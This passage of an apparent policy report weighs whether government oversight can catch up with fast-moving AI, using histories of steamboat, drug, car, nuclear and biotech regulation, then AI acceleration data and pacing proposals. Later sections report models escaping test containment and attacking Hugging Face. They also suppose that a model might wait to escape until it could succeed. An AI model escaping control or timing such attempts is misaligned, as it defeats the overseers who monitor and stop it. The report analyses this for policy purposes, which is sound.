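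The law that Congress finally passed in 1906 banned misbranded and adulterated drugs but let companies sell a drug without showing that it was safe. Officials had to prove a label false before they could remove a product (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims that a medicine worked. Congress amended the law the next year to cover such claims, but officials had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. The government lost a case against a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes, even though it showed the jury death certificates of diabetics who had taken the extract.

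The FDA asked for a new law in 1933, and the bill stalled for five years. In 1937 a company in Tennessee sold a medicine dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze, which killed 107 people, many of them children. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* notes that the company had broken the law only by calling its product an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs that contained ethanol. In June 1938 Congress passed the new law, which required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

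The 1938 act had gaps too. A drug was approved automatically if the FDA failed to act on its application in time, and companies never had to show that their drugs worked. In 1962, while Senator Estes Kefauver was already holding hearings on drug companies' claims, Americans learned that a sleeping pill called thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of European babies. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. That October, Congress required companies to prove effectiveness with controlled studies and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

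Capacity grew along with these powers. The drug laboratory had one employee when it opened in 1903, and by 2006 its successor had more than 2,200. *How FDA Grew*, in Pharmaceutical Executive, reports that the FDA reviewed some 13,000 applications for new drugs between 1938 and 1962, or more than 500 a year. The 1962 law created a backlog, because about 4,000 drugs that the agency had approved for safety alone were already on sale. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them.

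This growth was impressive but slow. The drug staff went from one employee to 2,200 in 103 years, doubling about every nine years. Oversight improved more than the staff numbers show, since an official in 2006 had better methods and much stronger powers than one in 1903. Even so, if danger doubled every six months, as in some of this report's earlier examples, it would double about 18 times while the staff doubled once.

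### Cars

Americans drove for about seventy years before Congress passed a federal law on car safety. Crashes killed some 47,000 people in 1965, but a scandal, rather than the death toll or any single accident, prompted Congress to act. General Motors had hired investigators to look into the private life of Ralph Nader, who had published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about dangerous car designs. In 1966 Congress passed a safety act unanimously and created the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which could require carmakers to develop safety features they would not have built otherwise.

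The agency's power to do this soon shrank. Mashaw and Harfst report in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that the agency lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a new technology was practical, which could not exist until someone had put the technology into cars.

Cars of the 1974 model year had a device that kept them from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. Safety advocates thought this could save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated it, and Congress banned the device.

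By the mid-1980s NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, had mostly stopped making rules and was ordering recalls of defective cars, which courts readily upheld. A federal survey published in 2008 traced only 2.4 percent of accidents to vehicle failure, so recalls could prevent few of them. Mashaw and Harfst call 1987 to 2002 the "Ice Age" of rulemaking. When the agency returned to making rules, it mostly required features that carmakers were already installing. Mashaw and Harfst see this as intelligent adaptation to hostile courts and politicians, though they think the delay over airbags may have cost lives.

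Driving still became much safer. The death rate per 100 million vehicle miles was 24 in 1921 and 5.5 in 1966. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, the second-lowest on record. The rate fell by about 3.2 percent a year in the 45 years before the federal law and about 2.7 percent a year in the 59 years after it.

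The law may still have helped. The fatality rate had been rising for five years when Congress acted, and it began to fall soon afterward. The easiest improvements also tend to come early, so the rate might have leveled off without federal rules. But NHTSA's research suggests much of the decline would have happened anyway. Recent progress has been uneven. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* shows that the rate was already 1.08 in 2014 and rose considerably before coming back down.

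The history of the car industry therefore supports the first premise better than the second. Oversight was absent for decades, grew very quickly and then became much weaker, while cars became safer under both strong and weak regulation.

### Rules that came early

In two of the six cases, government had real control when the technology arrived or soon after. Congress put all nuclear technology under the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, eleven years before the first full-scale civil nuclear power plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors, but only with a license from the commission. The government could require licenses because it had invented the technology and controlled the fuel.

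Early oversight of nuclear power was weak because the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it under the 1954 Atomic Energy Act. Critics argued that the commission was lenient on safety to help the industry grow. Congress split up the commission in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still new when a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed poor operator training and slow communication. The commission responded by tightening its training requirements and stationing inspectors at every plant. The accident caused no confirmed deaths, so oversight can improve without a fatal accident.

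Recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms, is the clearest case of rules being written soon after a technology arrived. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford made the first such molecules in 1972. Two years later, Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that set stricter laboratory containment for riskier experiments and banned the most dangerous ones.

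The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, which at the time covered most of the relevant research. Congress debated bills to extend them to private companies but passed none. Oversight started strong and became weaker from 1978, when NIH began relaxing the guidelines as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

AI resembles these two cases in some ways, so early oversight is possible. Britain set up its testing institute before any AI disaster, and researchers have been warning about the technology for years. But governments have fewer ready-made ways to impose oversight on AI, because they do not own the leading models the way they once owned every reactor, and they pay for little of the research. Companies also have more to lose. The biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 gave up some months of work, whereas an AI company that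 stops alone may lose its market to a competitor.

### How a disaster produces an agency

The political scientist John Kingdon explained sudden changes in policy in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood shifts with elections and public opinion, largely independently of one another. Occasionally the three come together and open what he called a policy window. An advocate with a proposal ready can then get it passed, but the window usually closes soon.

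Disasters often create an opportunity for new oversight. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), called them focusing events. These are sudden and fairly rare, they harm a particular place or group or reveal that worse harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn about them at the same time. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, thought that individual steamboat disasters moved legislators more than any "cold calculation of total losses and relative risks".

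The steamboat and drug laws fit this account closely. Congress passed the 1838 act about ten weeks after the *Moselle* explosion, the 1938 act within about nine months of the elixir deaths, and the 1962 amendments about three months after the thalidomide story broke. In each case a bill or a set of hearings was already under way, and the disaster led more legislators to support an idea that specialists had been developing for years.

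The statute then creates or strengthens a regulator, which collects information nobody had before. Steamboat inspectors saw hundreds of boilers a year and learned which ones failed. The 1962 amendments required drug companies to report harmful effects, and these reports gave the FDA evidence for further requests to Congress. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews, which allowed it to increase its staff for new drug applications by 60 percent.

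A first law written in a hurry, or weakened to get votes, often needs replacing:

| First law | Why it fell short | Replacement | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | No test for boilers to pass; owners paid the inspectors | 1852 | 14 |
| Drugs, 1906 | Officials had to prove a label false | 1938 | 32 |
| Drugs, 1938 | No proof that a drug worked; approval by default | 1962 | 24 |
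| Nuclear power, 1954 | One agency both promoted and regulated | 1974 | 20 |

The average wait for the replacement was more than 22 years. If Congress passed a frontier AI law in 2027 that proved as weak as the steamboat act of 1838, even the shortest wait in the table would put its replacement in 2041. Countries can move faster, as the EU did when it amended its AI Act within two years of its entry into force. But weak first laws have rarely been fixed quickly, which is a risk for legislators who accept one because they expect to fix it soon.

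The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, had most of the features of a focusing event. It was sudden and suggested that worse could happen, but nobody died. Congress had not passed a law in response by early December. The 1938 drug act came about nine months after the event that prompted it, so it is too soon to rule one out.

### Social media

Oversight of social media grew slowly in Europe and hardly at all in the United States. A 1996 law protects American websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. SixDegrees, often described as the first social network, opened the next year, and Facebook in 2004. Germany passed a law on illegal posts in 2017. The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, and from 2023 the European Commission could investigate the largest platforms. The Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, in December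 2025.

Several events could have prompted the United States to regulate social media. In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress for two days. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill on children's online safety, but the House never voted on it before that Congress ended. Twenty years after Facebook's launch, the country still had no federal agency with the power to inspect how a large platform worked.

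Several things kept these events from producing an American regulator. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does to teenagers, and the companies hold most of the data that could settle the question. The First Amendment limits what government can require of websites that publish speech. The harm is also spread over millions of people and many years, so there was no single disaster like the *Moselle* explosion.

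AI could cause both kinds of harm. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, legislators would probably respond as they did to the elixir. If people slowly handed more decisions to systems nobody understood, there might be no such event to prompt a response, and oversight could stall for decades, as it did with social media.

### What the California report concluded

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three scholars to lead a study of how California should govern advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which came out of that request, looks at the history of several industries and technologies, and it helped shape SB 53.

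Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the internet's history that early design choices persist and that the chance to correct them does not last. The internet's designers built its basic protocols for a small group of users who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the network's weaknesses remained and became very hard to remove once businesses depended on it.

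By the 1950s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Tobacco companies confirmed this in their own studies, which only they had, while publicly emphasizing doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a mild one-sentence warning on each pack. Bommasani and colleagues add that weak federal regulation overrode stronger efforts by the states. Opponents of federal AI bills that would override state laws make much the same point.

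Oil companies also predicted global warming accurately in private while calling it uncertain in public. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from both industries that governments should use developers' expertise but have outsiders check their claims. They recommend public disclosure, independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting accidents. They also describe, more briefly, examples that turned out better, such as pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts.

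These recommendations are sensible, but the cases provide little evidence of how well they would work. None of the longer histories includes a company that faced such rules early and behaved better as a result. Bommasani and colleagues report that some reviewers of their draft thought the cases included too few policy failures and that AI companies were more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies. The first criticism applies more to the seat belt case than to the internet or tobacco cases, where oversight came late or did little.

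They also acknowledge limits to the comparison. The American seat belt requirement took effect in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern belt, and they think society has "just a fraction of the time" to settle rules for AI. A person can also lower their own risk by buckling up or not smoking, but nobody can opt out of a society that AI has transformed.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

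Societies survived every disaster that led them to improve oversight. Governments could not learn from a permanent loss of human control over AI, so smaller accidents would have to come first, and people would have to recognize them as warnings. Steamboat boilers exploded several times a year for decades, providing many such warnings. AI may provide some too, as the Hugging Face attack suggests. But a failed attempt to escape human control would alert people, so a model able to predict this might have reason to wait until it could succeed.

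The older technologies also changed slowly compared with the agencies that regulated them. According to Hunter, the western steamboat engine was fully developed by the end of the 1830s. When Congress required pressure tests in 1852, inspectors could use the same method on almost every boat, and it stayed valid for years. A test for hidden goals that works on one generation of AI models may fail on the next, which could arrive a few months later.

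As car technology began to change faster, NHTSA supplemented its rules with voluntary agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. This suggests that rapid change can push even a regulator that has had fifty years to mature toward weaker tools. A voluntary agreement may still have been reasonable for automatic brakes, since carmakers can advertise them and buyers want them.

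People who write about regulation tend to pick steamboats, drugs and aircraft because each has a well-known agency with a founding story, and this choice makes history look more encouraging than it was. They discuss leaded gasoline less often. It went on sale in 1923, and the next year five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. This focusing event led New York City to ban the fuel and the Surgeon General to call a conference. But a federal committee then found no good reason to prohibit leaded gasoline, and sales resumed. The government did not begin phasing it out until the 1970s, and the ban for ordinary road vehicles took effect in 1996.

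The six cases show that oversight can grow, sometimes within months of a disaster. But steamboats were in use for 45 years before they got an effective law, and cars for about 70 before they got a federal regulator, so the record gives little reason to expect rapid growth just after transformative AI arrives. Because the cases were chosen partly for their fame, they can't show how often oversight becomes effective. A fair test of the second premise would list dangerous technologies without regard to what happened later, then count how many had effective oversight after ten or twenty years.

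## Whether oversight can keep pace when AI speeds up AI research

Frontier models change much faster than steamboat boilers did, and AI companies now use them to develop the next models. If that speeds up progress, government oversight could improve every year after transformative AI arrives and still fall further behind.

The argument starts with AI systems taking over more of the work of AI research, such as writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results. Better systems do this work faster, and they also speed up research in other fields, some of it dangerous. Meanwhile, committees hold hearings, agencies read public comments and judges hear appeals at about the same speed as before. This challenges the third premise, that oversight grows faster than danger, because danger would grow more quickly during the years when governments are supposed to catch up.

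### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), the best-known case for such an acceleration, argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. A century of progress here means roughly what the world could expect by 2125 if technology kept advancing at the last century's pace.

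Their argument depends on AI research effort growing much faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. This growth starts to matter a great deal only once AI does a large share of the world's research.

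Suppose AI and human research effort are equal at the start of some year, and call each 100. A year later, human effort is about 104 and AI effort is 2,500, so the total has grown thirteenfold.

Progress would become less than 13 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easiest discoveries first. Even if the pace of progress rose only with the square root of research effort, a tenfold speed-up would require a hundred times the human effort. At this growth rate, AI would supply that about 17 months after matching the human effort.

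The argument assumes that AI will be able to replace human researchers in most fields, and that current trends will continue until then and for some time after. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some slowing. They think the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as electricity supply.

It also assumes that few steps in research must stay at their present speed. If a tenth of the time needed for a typical discovery goes to steps that can't be sped up, such as growing cells or following patients, research could become at most ten times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. If those steps took 30 percent of the time, the limit would be about 3.3 times. Fitting a century of research into a decade is therefore possible only if such steps take no more than a tenth of research time on average.

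MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics and computer science. Events since then fit this. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes mathematicians as in disarray over the proof. No field that depends on slow experiments has had a comparable year. AI research is closer to mathematics than to those fields, though its experiments need a lot of computing power.

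If technology did advance at ten times its ordinary pace, familiar procedures would cover much more change:

| Procedure | Time it takes | Ordinary change in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment period on an American rule | 60 days | 20 months |
| A two-year rulemaking | 2 years | 20 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to first formal requests | 64 months | 53 years |
| Google's appeal against its 2017 EU fine | 7 years | 70 years |

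If AI progress became ten times faster, a rule that took two years to write would be about as outdated as a rule on computers that officials began in 1975 and finished in 1995. Those officials would have started with mainframes in mind and published the rule after the World Wide Web had opened to the public.

Haste also changes what people decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at ten times its actual speed, lasting 31 hours and leaving President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

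However, a century of technological progress would not necessarily increase danger proportionally, because some of the new technology would help defenders, for example by producing vaccines faster. Some rules also stay useful for a long time. A ban on helping anyone make a pandemic virus could still work after twenty years of technical change, but a rule that names a particular test or kind of chip could not.

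### Measured rates of progress

Nobody has observed a tenfold acceleration. What researchers have measured so far are rates for separate parts of AI development.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. Each model designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, the same coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. The score measured how efficiently the model used computing power. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and AI models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

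Computing power is growing more slowly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, at least at Anthropic. He added that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year.

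| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of AI models at choosing experiments (TasteVal) | 3 months | 16-fold |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms (Ho and colleagues) | 4.6 months | 6-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter (Epoch AI) | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Evaluation staff at the EU's AI Office, if it has 160 by the end of 2030 | 24 months | 1.4-fold |

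The last row is an outside request rather than a plan, and one official can do more with better tools. Even so, the last row differs greatly from the others.

These figures don't measure how fast danger grows. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale measures AI ability the way Celsius measures temperature, with each added unit always meaning the same amount of improvement. A model that uses computing power 16 times as efficiently is not 16 times as dangerous, and a small rise in another score might be enough to make a model useful to a terrorist.

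AI progress seems to have accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A single improvement in method can explain this, so the result doesn't show that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

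Direct estimates of that effect were modest early in 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimated that AI tools made research engineering at leading companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and about 1.6 times as fast by the time the post was written, shortly before Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Engineering is only part of research. If it takes half the time, making it 1.6 times as fast makes research as a whole about 1.2 times as fast.

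That estimate is already old for this field. In November METR reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). This is bad news for governments because once models pass nearly every task in a test, the test no longer shows how much better the next model is. Officials could therefore learn of an acceleration only after it was well under way.

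A shortage of computing power might still hold AI research back, because many algorithms work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If most discoveries were like this, automated researchers would need ever more chips to make progress, and adding more of these researchers would help less. Davidson thinks the effect is real but small, given how companies probably measure their progress. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

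#### Thresholds that go out of date

Algorithmic progress has already weakened the FRONTIER Act's original threshold of 10^26 training operations, which California's SB 53 also uses. On December 4, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that outperformed every other model in some respect.

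IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that McCandlish thinks the Hugging Face attack fell outside the scope of regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, even though it expects this to cover more of its own models than of its competitors'.

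A lower threshold would go out of date too. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 15 months. Cutting the threshold tenfold would therefore keep it useful for only about 15 more months, less time than the EU's institutions took to agree on the text of the AI Act. McCandlish wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how much they speed up research. Those are better targets, but they are harder to measure. An official can count operations from a company's records, while measuring abilities takes scarce experts whom testing bodies struggle to hire.

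### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the main opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products, and they argue that each has its own speed limits. A company may need only a few months to finish a model that can read X-rays, but a hospital still has to buy it, connect it to its records, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Because of these limits, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades.

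In November 2026, after a year of rapid progress, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how quickly it has effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may find candidate drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years.

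If they are right, regulators of AI in ordinary use have time to learn. Suppose the share of hospitals that let AI make treatment decisions rises from 1 percent to 50 percent over 15 years. An agency that needs five years to write and enforce a rule can try three times in that period, each time using evidence from the hospitals that adopted AI first.

The three authors also doubt that AI is close to automating AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between how well it does on tasks where success is easy to check and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents produced whole research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

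TasteVal seems to conflict with the paper rejections, but the two tests measure different skills. An agent can be better than an expert at choosing the next experiment on a set task and still be unable to pick a worthwhile question or write a convincing paper about it. A company could also speed up its research a lot without full automation, if its human researchers chose the questions and AI did nearly everything else. The rejected papers are therefore stronger evidence against a sudden end to human involvement in research than against a substantial acceleration.

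Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption:

| Danger | What has to happen first | Does slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Many employers replace workers with AI | Yes |
| Failure of hospitals or banks that depend on one model | They build their operations around it | Yes |
| A small group uses AI to make a virus or attack a power grid | One capable group gets access | Very little |
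| A model escapes its developer's control | A developer trains and runs it | No |
| A company or faction uses secret AI to seize power | A few people control a very capable model | No |

The third danger needs only a few users, and the last two could arise inside one laboratory before the public has heard of the model. There have been early signs of this. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were in a test environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after another agent escaped from an environment meant to contain it. Unreleased models also found the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

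Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will stay in control because they decide how much power to give AI. In these escapes, though, the models gained access that nobody had decided to give them. The harm was limited, and people noticed and stopped the work, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control is possible. But that control depended on the developer's own monitoring, and no regulator played any part.

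Governments therefore face dangers on two different timetables. A labor ministry may have decades to respond to unemployment. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating coding to dominating human experts in 18 months, less time than a single two-year rulemaking. Ordinary rulemaking can work for slow dangers like unemployment, but for fast ones a government needs its information and powers in place beforehand.

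Kapoor and colleagues give little reason to expect oversight to improve by itself. They criticize both people who want to keep existing institutions as they are and people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They say institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose, and they call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense.

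### Governments that use AI themselves

Governments could try to speed up by using AI too. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) imagines export-control officials with systems that monitor compliance automatically, a standards agency that tests new models quickly, and legislators with software that finds conflicts between a bill and existing law.

How much time AI is likely to save depends on which steps in a procedure it can shorten. Suppose a rulemaking takes 24 months, of which 14 go to analysis, drafting and reading comments. The other ten go to the public comment period, review by other agencies and the time companies get to prepare. If AI made the first group of tasks ten times as fast, the rulemaking would take 11.4 months, about half as long. If technology also advanced ten times as fast, more than nine years of change at the ordinary pace would happen in that time.

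A legislature could shorten the remaining ten months by changing the law. But those months exist so that people outside government can find mistakes and object, which takes time even if they have AI to help them.

#### Why agencies are slow to adopt AI

Vaintrob's evidence is mostly from 2024 and early 2025. US private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI, and the difference was growing. Public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that would regulate AI companies had a small share of the government's AI.

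She also reports signs of progress. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found in 2025 that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 in the same period. These counts don't measure how useful the systems are, since a chatbot that answers parking questions counts the same as a system that detects fraud in a national health program.

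Most of the causes she lists are older than AI. Skilled people are scarce and can earn more elsewhere. Agencies buy technology through complicated procedures, run old computer systems that don't connect, and must meet strict security requirements. An official who tries a new tool takes the blame if it fails and gets little credit if it works. AI adds another difficulty because it needs well-organized data, and much government data is sensitive, scattered across incompatible systems or still on paper.

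Price has become a smaller obstacle since she wrote. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to provide their chatbots for $1 for the first year. Low prices don't fix old databases or make managers less cautious, and an agency that has reorganized its work around a $1 product may have trouble dropping it when the price goes up.

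#### From a fixed delay to a growing gap

Vaintrob expects the gap between government and industry to widen. If AI ability grows faster than linearly, an agency that stays a fixed time behind falls further behind in ability. Suppose the length of the longest task that the best AI can complete unaided doubles every six months, and an agency always uses models that are 18 months old. When companies' AI can complete eight-hour tasks, the agency's can complete one-hour tasks. Two years later, companies' AI can complete 128-hour tasks and the agency's can complete 16-hour tasks, so the gap grows from 7 hours to 112.

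The companies' AI can do eight times as much as the agency's on both dates. How much the agency gains depends on what it uses AI for. If an AI that can do 16 hours of work unaided is enough to check a company's safety report properly, the agency is much better off than before. If the agency has to detect what the company's best model is hiding, the ratio matters more, and the agency is no better off because the ratio hasn't changed. When progress accelerates, the ratio also grows.

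Experience widens the gap in AI adoption between companies and government agencies. A company that uses AI well earns money and learns how to use the next model better, while an agency that has not started misses that experience. Vaintrob writes that the gap could stop widening if the government made adoption a top priority, AI progress stalled, or the government took more direct control of AI development.

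#### Haste and dependence

Vaintrob worries that if government agencies adopt AI too slowly, a visible failure or a change of priorities may later push them to automate in a rush, skipping tests and security checks. By then, AI systems would be more powerful, and therefore more dangerous to use carelessly, and there might be fewer suppliers to choose from. Adopting AI gradually lets an agency make its mistakes on less important work.

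The American military showed in 2026 that a government can use AI quickly where it values speed. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that the Maven system, supplied by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it remains unclear how much AI contributed. An agency handling hundreds of AI-generated findings a day would face similar pressure to accept them unchecked.

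An agency that relies on AI also relies on the AI's supplier. Vaintrob points out that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to evade oversight or influence policy, especially if an agency has too few experts to compare products. For example, a testing body might use one company's model to look for faults in that company's next model. If the first model tended to overlook a certain kind of fault, the tests would miss it too, and running more of them would not help.

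A dispute with a supplier can quickly put a government's AI tools in doubt. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that an appeals court upheld the designation in September, accepting the Pentagon's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

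AI could add a good deal to a government's expertise and help it make sense of information it already has, but it can't give an agency the right to see an unreleased model or force a company to obey an order. Those parts of state capacity still require legislation, which legislators would have to agree on at human speed.

### Slowing AI to the speed of oversight

The other way to close the gap is to slow AI down. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argues that such limits are needed to keep people in control. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

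Under this proposal, the companies would stop at each limit until oversight had caught up, however long that took, rather than hoping that oversight grows faster than the danger. If everyone kept to the agreement, the third premise would be true.

#### Perplexity as a yardstick

Companies need a common measure to agree on a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its perplexity is e^loss, so lower perplexity means better predictions. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

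Pachocki chose perplexity because he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so it should track progress however much of the research AI does. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He suggests that companies not cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

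Companies would have to calculate the number in the same way, as Davidmanheim points out. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a loss of 1.0 per token and the second 0.65, so the second seems much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead would remove the difference.

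Constantin notes larger omissions in Altman and Brockman's post, which doesn't give a first limit, specify who would check that companies comply, or set a penalty for breaking the agreement. OpenAI argues that common rules are necessary because a cautious company otherwise falls behind, and says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's proposal twelve days after it appeared and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he had three objections to perplexity as a yardstick. The first is that it measures only pretraining. Much recent progress has come from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing well at tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

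凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites figures comparing OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

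His next objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never uses the letter Z gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick at once. Catching subtler ones might require experts who can read the company's training code and data, and it may be unclear which changes count as cheating.

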